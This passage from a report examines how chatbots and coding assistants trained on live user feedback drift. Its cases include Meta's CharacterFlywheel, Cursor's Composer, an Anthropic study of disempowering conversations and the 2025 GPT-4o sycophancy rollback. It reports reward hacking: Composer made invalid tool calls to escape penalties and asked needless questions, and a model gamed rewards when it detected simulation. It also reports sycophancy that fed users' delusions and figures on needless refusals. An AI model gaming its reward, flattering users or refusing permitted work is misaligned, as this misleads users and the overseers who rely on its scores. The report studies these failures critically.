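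The heart model could also predict how users would react to versions not trained on hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on safety and accuracy.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Another team at Meta repeated the cycle of release and retraining many times. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. Each cycle had five steps:

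1. The team releases a version, records conversations, and filters and samples them.
2. Annotators compare alternative replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. The team trains a reward model on these choices, and smaller models to predict user signals, such as whether the user writes again within ten minutes.
4. The next version learns from high-scoring replies and then through reinforcement learning, which scores one reply at a time.
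5. The team evaluates candidates offline, then compares the best with the current version in a seven-day A/B test.

The A/B tests measure two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who were active at all:

depth = (total engagement in the group) / (number of users with any engagement)

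The definition leaves open what "engagement" counts, which could be messages or minutes.

Depth can rise without anyone using the product more. Suppose 50 people each send 10 messages a week and another 50 each send 50, so that depth is 30 messages per person. If half of the light users leave, the remaining 75 people send 2,750 messages and depth rises to about 37. Breadth falls, so a company needs both measures to notice that people have left.

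Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. Over all 15 versions, needless refusals in a test based on users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%.

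### Why version 12 failed

The reward model preferred version 12's replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on prompts from users' conversations, the highest rate yet and above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, it preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

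Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aim to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

This ceiling limits how far each version can move from the last, but the changes can still add up over a series of versions. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. If these odds multiply from version to version, as they do in the type of reward model the team used, after five steps the newest version would beat the original at odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88% of the time. The penalty for drifting from a reference model does not prevent this either, because the reference is a moving average that follows the new versions.

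Nie and colleagues also decided against using predicted user signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. They had found four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up ratings favours long answers over questions.
- **Endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
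- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
- **Earlier turns.** The reward model gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

All four arise because the reward model learns which replies occur alongside approval rather than which ones cause it. The goodbyes from the chatbot trained on hearts show what can happen when training uses such a score.

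The team predicted whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies for the training set. This weakened the influence of user signals but didn't remove it, because annotators still chose the more engaging reply and the team still judged each version by a week of users' behaviour.

### How one version affects the next

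The team kept records across versions, so its experiments also show how quickly training data becomes outdated. The researchers trained the same model on prompts, meaning the conversation leading up to a reply, from either the latest version's conversations or older conversations. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This supports the preference for on-policy data, though only the prompts came from users' conversations, and the model wrote new replies during training.

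The reward models also became less accurate quickly. One trained on comparisons collected up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on similar data from that collection, but only 57.2% on data from mid-October. Guessing would score 50%. The conversations, characters and replies had all changed, so the drop does not prove that users' standards had changed too. But it does mean that the team had to keep collecting judgements on recent conversations, which earlier versions had helped to shape.

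Habits can also pass from one version to the next without any reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the conversation history, which contained replies written by an earlier version, because a language model tends to imitate the style of earlier replies. They now clean the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

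A developer trying to remove sycophancy could correct the reward model and still train the next version on conversations full of the previous version's flattery.

### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor runs the fastest of these cycles. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that each round turns billions of tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the coding assistant Composer into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and runs a set of tests before release. They train on real users' sessions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

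In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The announcement gives no sample size or confidence intervals. Faster responses may explain some of the improvement in users' reactions. At Chai, adding a one-second delay without changing the replies shortened conversations by 3%.

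Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so they never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. If success earns 1 point and failure earns −1, a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

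The second was asking needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

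The heart-trained chatbot asked too few questions because questions rarely earned hearts, while Composer asked too many because asking let it avoid a penalty. Neither company intended to change how often its model asked questions. The restaurant system, whose reward covered the whole conversation, had neither problem.

### One robot with three rewards

The Meta and Cursor tests differ in their models, users and products as well as their rewards. A field study with a robot isolates the effect of the reward better. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a small talking robot beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. The robot gave directions and chatted with visitors in more than 1,400 encounters.

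The robot could speak slowly, normally or fast, and either concisely or in detail, which made six styles. It chose among them by Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each style's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and uses the style with the highest value. Each success or failure updates that style's distribution, so the method still tries uncertain styles occasionally but increasingly uses the ones that have worked.

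Song and colleagues ran the same procedure with three definitions of success:

- When success meant a visitor's rating of at least 6 out of 7, the robot came to favour normal speed. It used the normal, detailed style in half of the encounters, while the normal, concise style had the highest success rate, at 63.3%.
- When success meant that the conversation ended with thanks or a farewell, the robot used the normal, concise style most often, and that style succeeded 39.2% of the time.
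- When success meant at least two exchanges, the robot mostly used the slow, concise and fast, detailed styles, which each succeeded about 60% of the time.

The fast, detailed style produced at least two exchanges in 70 of 117 encounters but a polite ending in none of eight. Song and colleagues suggest that a rapid flow of details gives people more to respond to and makes the conversation harder to end. The same software would produce different robots for a designer who wanted to help people find a shop quickly and for one who wanted to keep them talking.

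Not all of the differences are reliable. Under the two-exchange reward, the normal, concise style succeeded 55.6% of the time, close to the best-performing styles, and the robot tried the slow, detailed style only eight times. The researchers also had no fair baseline, because they tested randomly chosen styles mainly on holidays, when the mall had different visitors. Most people who pass a robot in a mall have little time to be changed by it, so the study shows how users' reactions shape a system but not how the system changes its users.

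Purchases can also serve as a reward. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained shopping assistants on records from real users. Reinforcement learning rewarded the assistant when the product a customer had bought appeared near the top of its recommendations. In a second stage, one copy of the model was given the customer's follow-up remark, and training moved the word choices of another copy, which was not given the remark, closer to those of the first.

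The reinforcement-learning stage used only sessions that ended in a purchase, so it could not teach the assistant when to advise against buying. The earlier assistant may also have influenced what people bought. Zhang and colleagues report improvements on recorded sessions, which cannot show how customers would react to the new assistant in a live test.

The table compares the systems that companies or researchers tested with live users.

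| System | User signal | Route into training | Horizon of the reward | Largest reported gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's characters | Writing again; not asking for another reply | A reward model picks one of four replies; weights unchanged | The next message or two | Conversations up to 70% longer; 30.3% more users active on day 30 | No measure of harm |
| Meta's chatbot | Heart reactions | A reward model's score in reinforcement learning | One reply | 28% more hearts | Lower helpfulness, more safety violations, needless goodbyes |
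| Meta's AI characters | Writing again; thumbs-up | Helps rank replies for the training set; annotators' choices supply the main reward | One reply, then seven days for judging a version | 8.8% more breadth and 19.4% more depth, in different versions | Version 12 used more emojis and lost depth |
| Cursor's Composer | Responses to the assistant's work, including its edits | Rewards update the weights about every five hours | Usually within an hour | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages | Broken tool calls, needless questions |
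| Mall robot | Rating, polite ending or two exchanges | Updates the odds of choosing each speaking style | One encounter | No fair baseline | Some styles that suited one reward failed under another |

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model trains on real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. With real users, each attempted hack "becomes a bug report", because they are trying to get something done and complain when it goes wrong.

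Some evidence supports testing with users. Training in simulation gives models opportunities to cheat. Cursor reports that creating synthetic tasks at scale for the later Composer 2.5 led to unexpected reward hacking. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Meta's version 12 also supports testing with users, because Meta's reward model gave it an excellent score but users engaged with it less.

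But Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. Users may well have found the questions annoying, yet the reward did not fall enough to discourage Composer from asking them. A complaint acts as a bug report only if the company records it and someone looks for the cause. Jackson and colleagues make their argument conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and reward hacking casts doubt on whether the reward does.

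Users are also poor at reporting harms they cannot see yet. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and they slowed later work.

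Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Code that works but is needlessly complicated can stay in a project for months, and it would count as a success under the measure of edits kept. The programmer who later struggles with it may not be the one who accepted the edit, and may not connect the problem to Composer's suggestion.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and He and colleagues used configuration files to infer when projects adopted Cursor. The projects had adopted it by March 2025, a year before the company described real-time training for Composer. The results therefore show a kind of harm that this training signal could miss, but they do not show that the training caused it. Jackson and colleagues expect later assistants to work on longer tasks, so that users judge a finished result instead of a single edit. User signals would then reflect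 a longer period, though probably not the months over which the problems in these projects built up.

In conversation, users may reward harmful behavior. A programmer dislikes a broken tool call as soon as it appears, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that wrongly took their side. Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded a chatbot for inventing bookings because they could not see the error. Live users are therefore most useful for exposing reward hacking that quickly annoys them, and least useful for exposing hacks they like or cannot see.

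### What a seven-day engagement test cannot see

A seven-day A/B test can reliably show that one version makes people use a product more than another does, but not whether they are better off. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes an account from a user who chatted almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Such a user would raise both breadth and depth in Meta's tests.

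*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but a reward for longer conversations could still favour such messages, even if designers would not want to reward them.

The main measures of replies that Nie and colleagues list include length, emojis, positive sentiment, preachiness and needless refusals, but not flattery or dependence. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which could reflect kinder characters, more flattering ones, or both.

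A week is also too short to tell which way an effect will go. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost much of their advantage in engagement over the month, while attachment grew. By contrast, the effect of Chai's reward models on retention increased over 30 days. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of designing for warmth and continued engagement. It reports that people's reliance on chatbots escalated well before they were in acute distress. A test run before the distress became acute would record only an increase in use.

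The next test will exclude some of the people whom a version has harmed. Most users who disliked the style of version 8 and left the product, for example, would not be there to judge version 14. Each test therefore measures the preferences of a group that earlier versions helped to select, as in Krueger and colleagues' example of the news recommender. The tests also leave out people who never used the product. If Marta chatted with one of these characters instead of calling her sister, the test would count Marta's messages but not measure any effect on her sister.

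Randomized tests also cannot detect a change that both groups share. Suppose Marta has come to expect agreement after a year with earlier versions. Users like her are in both groups, so the test compares how well two versions suit people who already expect agreement. It cannot show how those people would have judged the versions a year earlier. The total growth in engagement cannot show this either, since Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates do not account for all of it.

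To measure the accumulated effect, a company could keep a random group of users on an early version for a year while everyone else received the updates. It could then give both groups the same new version for a short time and compare their ratings. If the group that had received the updates rated flattering replies more highly, that would be evidence that the updates had changed users' standards. The company would also have to track who left each group, because a difference in who stayed could produce the same result.

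## What records of real conversations show

Live tests measure messages, reactions and return visits, but rarely what people and chatbots wrote to each other. Stored conversations contain that detail, and they include types of users too rare to affect a trial's averages. But nobody assigned these users to their chatbots at random, so the records can seldom show what caused what.

### A week of conversations with Claude

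*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might lead people away from the facts or their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They call people disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. It has three kinds:

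| Kind of potential | A severe case | Most common mechanism | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | Agreeing with what the user already believes | Escalates |
| Value judgement distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | Verdicts on people's characters | Stays steady |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many personal decisions | Complete messages for the user to send | Usually stays steady |

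Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

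Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone like Marta, who asks about her family.

To check the ratings, a person independently rated 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is good enough for comparing topics, but not for measuring how often rare cases occur. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it rated, as having severe reality distortion potential. If it had wrongly applied that label to 0.5% of the conversations it rated, nearly half of the severe cases would be mistakes. A sample of 50 would probably not reveal such a rare error. In a separate test, the first filter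 made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the moderate or severe cases.

The escalating conversations resemble the spirals in the model by Chandra and colleagues. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that someone was watching them, the chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users returned with larger theories. Most of the distortion came from the chatbot agreeing with users or making falsely precise claims about things nobody could know, such as what another person was thinking. The chatbot rarely invented facts outright.

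Clear signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values. Some in the second group sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Most people in the first group still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it.

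### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers could use them to look for changes over time. They sampled 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

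The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. People also rated more conversations about personal subjects, but this explains only part of the increase, because the rates rose within the riskiest subjects too. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

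Better models could also have raised the share without any change in the risky conversations. Suppose 4 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and 30 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 4 of the remaining 85 conversations are risky, and the share rises from 4% to 4.7%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new versions may contribute to a feedback loop by changing who uses Claude, who leaves ratings and how people behave.

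The ratings are more directly relevant to training. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential of each kind. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it is not merely the result of people rating personal advice more generously than faulty code. Timing could explain part of the gap, since monthly approval rose from 75.7% to 83.6% over the period and the risky conversations came disproportionately from later months. But monthly approval never exceeded 83.7%, so timing can account for at most about four percentage points.

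Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. The low ratings are partly explained by how the researchers found these cases, since they identified many of them from users' expressions of regret. The contrast still matters for training because people who regret a message can report the fault, whereas people who have come to believe a conspiracy theory are more like Bob, who approves of having been converted.

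These ratings cannot show how the same person would have rated a reply that questioned the belief. Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments provide better evidence on that point, and participants in them preferred the replies that took their side.

Sharma and colleagues also compared each subject's popularity with its disempowerment potential month by month. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence of what users want, because there were only about 14 monthly figures, and any two quantities that rise steadily over that period will be strongly correlated.

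### Testing a reward model

A company need not train directly on thumbs ratings, so the researchers also tested one of the reward models used in training. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user who wanted the chatbot to confirm a belief, judge someone or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce a disempowering reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the reply it scored highest from sets of increasing size.

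As the reward model chose from larger sets of replies, the share of its picks that were disempowering barely changed. That share would have risen if the model tended to score disempowering replies higher than others, and fallen if it tended to score them lower. Its scores therefore did not show the preference seen in users' ratings, but training on those scores would do little to remove a tendency that the chatbot already had.

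Some of the replies counted as disempowering may not have been bad. In one example, a tired user with a report due had not eaten by early afternoon and asked the chatbot to decide what to do. The reward model gave 0.84 to a reply that told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. It gave −0.14 to a reply that offered similar advice but left the decision to the user. Many people would prefer the first reply even on reflection. The model that classified the replies also sometimes gave identical advice different labels because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

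Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations for users' high ratings. Short-term ratings may be flawed because they record how a reply feels before its consequences appear, or users may really want to defer to the chatbot. If users do want to defer, designers who made the chatbot keep returning decisions to them would be imposing their own idea of independence.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found evidence of opposing attitudes toward sycophancy in 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often sought affirming replies on purpose. Others resented flattery and tested for it, for example by proposing deliberately bad business ideas. The researchers searched for posts using words related to sycophancy,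 so their sample shows the range of attitudes but not how common each one is.

Users may approve of a reply because they wanted to defer to the system or because a pleasant reply misled them. Ratings given after users see how the advice turned out would help to separate these explanations. Users who wanted to defer should still approve, while those who were misled should not, unless they still hold a false belief.

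### Whether users' ideas become more alike

The study of Claude looked at conversations one at a time, whereas Qiu and colleagues, who proved the lock-in theorem, looked for a feedback loop across a whole population. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between 167,062 people and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gathered through a site offering access to these models. If each new version returns users' own ideas to them, users' messages should become less diverse after its release.

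The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader groups nearer the root. They concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To compare two concepts, they found the smallest branch that contains both. Their measure, lineage diversity, is

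D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

where T is the number of concepts in the tree, B is the number in the smallest branch shared by a pair, and the average covers random pairs of concepts from users' messages. If all pairs are unrelated, B equals T and D is 1. If all the concepts are identical, B is 1 and D is 0. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, D is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 100.

A small increase in near-identical messages can look like a large loss of diversity on this measure. If 99% of pairs in the same tree were unrelated and only 1% were identical, the average of T/B would be about 101, and D would again be 0.5. To limit this effect, the researchers removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated use of the site.

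Over the whole year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among conversations with GPT-4 but rose among those with GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains such a large difference. They suggest that some increases occurred because people learned to use chatbots for more purposes. Such learning could hide or outweigh a loss of diversity.

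The test of new versions checked whether the slope of the diversity trend changed suddenly on the day the site switched versions. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden change on that day suggests the switch mattered. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could test. Other measures broadly agreed for two of them but gave mixed results for the third, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125.

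A second analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, language, the passage of time and other factors. Diversity was lower after version updates on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, it was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Even if the new versions caused these changes, they may not have done so by repeating users' beliefs back to them. A new version may write in a different style, refuse different requests or be better at particular tasks, and any of these could change what people ask. The collection also records only what people typed, and someone who asks fewer kinds of political question may hold the same opinions as before. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. They recommend randomised experiments, which could, for example,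 use a browser extension to alter the chatbot's replies.

### Records from people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines in detail the chat records of 19 people who reported suffering psychological harm or whose families reported it. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had appeared in news reports. About half of the records included new pseudoscientific theories, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

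The records contain 391,562 messages, and two participants account for almost half of them. The researchers therefore calculated the share of messages with each feature for each person, then averaged those shares across people. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

After reading through the records, the team defined 28 codes, such as "the assistant claims others admire or respect the user". A Gemini model read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. Five of the codes count as sycophancy:

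| Code | Average share of the chatbot's messages |
|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% |
| Gives the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Restates what the user has said | 36.3% |
| Claims that others admire the user | 3.6% |
| Explains away contrary evidence | 2.7% |

A message can have several codes. The paper gives the share of messages with at least one sign of sycophancy as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another.

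These totals depend heavily on what counts as sycophancy. Restating someone's words is also part of good listening, and the code for praise includes reassurance. The model also applied the codes too freely. In a check of 280 randomly chosen pairs of a message and a code, it marked the code as present in 49, while most human raters did so in 25. In another sample, people agreed with only 4 of the 13 messages that the model had marked as giving the user grand significance, but with 15 of the 18 it had marked as praise.

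In the recorded conversations, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The user's next message could then build on that claim. These figures show that such messages tend to occur together, but a role-play the user had already requested could explain both the user's romantic interest and the chatbot's replies.

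The study has no comparison group of people who used the same models as heavily without harm. If the chatbot also praised those people in 65% of its messages, praise alone could not explain why some users became deluded. Because the researchers selected people who had been harmed, the records cannot show how common such harm is. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is better suited to that question, but it examined each conversation separately. Neither study followed ordinary users from their first conversation. By doing that, researchers could discover what distinguishes the people who are harmed.

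### Users' replies as training data

The records could also serve as training data, which matters because few people click a rating button. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' feedback contains information that language models cannot detect for themselves.

The feedback in users' replies is hard to train on. Liu and colleagues used replies from WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of conversations, to test whether a model learns more from what users said than from knowing only whether they were satisfied. The extra detail helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Their paper's title calls users' replies a useful way to understand people but "noisy as a learning signal".

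Part of the difficulty is that one reply can mix general corrections with personal requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each reply into parts and compare each part with the user's original request. If someone asked for a pasta recipe, the parts of the next message would fall into three classes:

- **Fix:** every fully correct answer must have this property, for example "you left out the cooking time".
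- **Spec:** only some correct answers have it, for example "make it vegan".
- **Null:** it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, for example "now write me a poem".

The method trains two small additions to the same model. The first is trained on the fixes, and it changes the model's default behaviour. The second is trained on the specs. It takes each request and draft reply, and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. Unlike Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter, this method is meant to learn when a remark like the one about vegan food applies.

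In a collection of replies from real users, about 19% of the parts were fixes, 43% were specs and 38% were null. Real users gave feedback that was relevant, specific and practical enough to use fully in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users. The gap remained after Li and colleagues matched the types of task (54.0% and 96.7%). A training method that works with simulated users may therefore get much less usable feedback after deployment.

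Training on the real users' replies raised one model's score on a test of following instructions from 65.9% to 69.7%. Its win rate against the original logged replies, as judged by a reward model trained on user feedback, rose by only about one percentage point. When the researchers removed the training examples of deciding to leave a draft alone, the test score fell to 57.6%, well below the original 65.9%, so a system that tries to act on every kind of remark can become worse at doing what people ask.

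Sorting replies this way separates corrections from personal preferences, but it doesn't separate good preferences from harmful ones. Suppose Marta tells the chatbot that it should have taken her side against her sister. If the sorting model rates side-taking as one acceptable answer among several, it labels her remark a spec, and the system may learn to take sides in similar quarrels. The remark is labeled null if the model rates side-taking as wrong. The model that does the sorting is the one about to be trained, so if it is already sycophantic, it could classify requests for flattery as useful feedback.

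## Two documented failures, Tay in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2025

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, and OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025, both within days of release. Both companies then explained publicly what had gone wrong. Accounts like these contain details that outsiders cannot find in chat logs, such as which tests the company ran and why it overruled a warning. But the company also decides what to leave out, and Microsoft disclosed very little about how Tay worked.

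### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter in the style of a young American woman. According to its website, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within hours, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within a day, and a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

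Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised that Friday, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft did not explain whether Tay, often cited as a chatbot that learned bigotry from its users, had learned from them in any lasting way. Tay could have repeated a message because a user asked it to, imitated the tone of the current conversation, or stored users' phrases and reused them with other people. Only the last would create a feedback loop between users, and it could do so without changing the model's weights. The press reports fit more than one of these explanations.

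Tay's abusers acted deliberately, so it made sense for Microsoft to plan for malicious users. Such planning would not have helped OpenAI in 2025, when the users whose ratings mattered were only clicking thumbs-up on replies they liked.

### Four days in April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI updated its personality several times. Users complained about flattery even before the update that the company withdrew. On 22 April 2025, Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* that users found the chatbot too eager to please after an update on 27 March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI's leaders had also received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with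 more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the new update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a short explanation |
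| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. OpenAI could change it within hours because doing so requires no training, but the company later noted that such changes affect replies less than training does.

Users complained about the new version immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

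The rollback restored a version that still had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to the late-March version to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, including the one now back in use. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They describe harm throughout the spring and summer, so the cases should not be attributed to four days in April. A collection of cases also cannot show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot.

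### What OpenAI said about the cause

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the short explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The longer explanation added that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy in combination with the others.

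One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

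A hypothetical example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose a candid reply earns 0.10 points more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.04 points towards flattery. Candour still leads by 0.06 after any one change and by 0.02 after any two. With all three, flattery leads by 0.02, and training starts to favour it. Dropping any one of the changes would have prevented this, so none of them can be singled out as the cause.

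OpenAI could measure how much each change contributed to the real system's sycophancy by training and comparing versions with every combination of the changes. Three changes would require eight versions. Neither of its explanations includes such a comparison, so they don't establish each change's contribution. They do establish that the update was sycophantic and which checks failed to stop it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Other evidence makes this plausible. Meta's researchers found that thumbs-up ratings cluster where users exchange thanks and flattery, and Claude's users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. But the March version was already too flattering, and OpenAI says it added the thumbs-based reward in April. The new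 reward therefore cannot explain all of the sycophancy, though it could have made it much worse.

It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected ratings for years, seemed to be using them this way for the first time. Three days earlier, OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI used the ratings less directly in earlier versions.

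### A failure that the tests called a success

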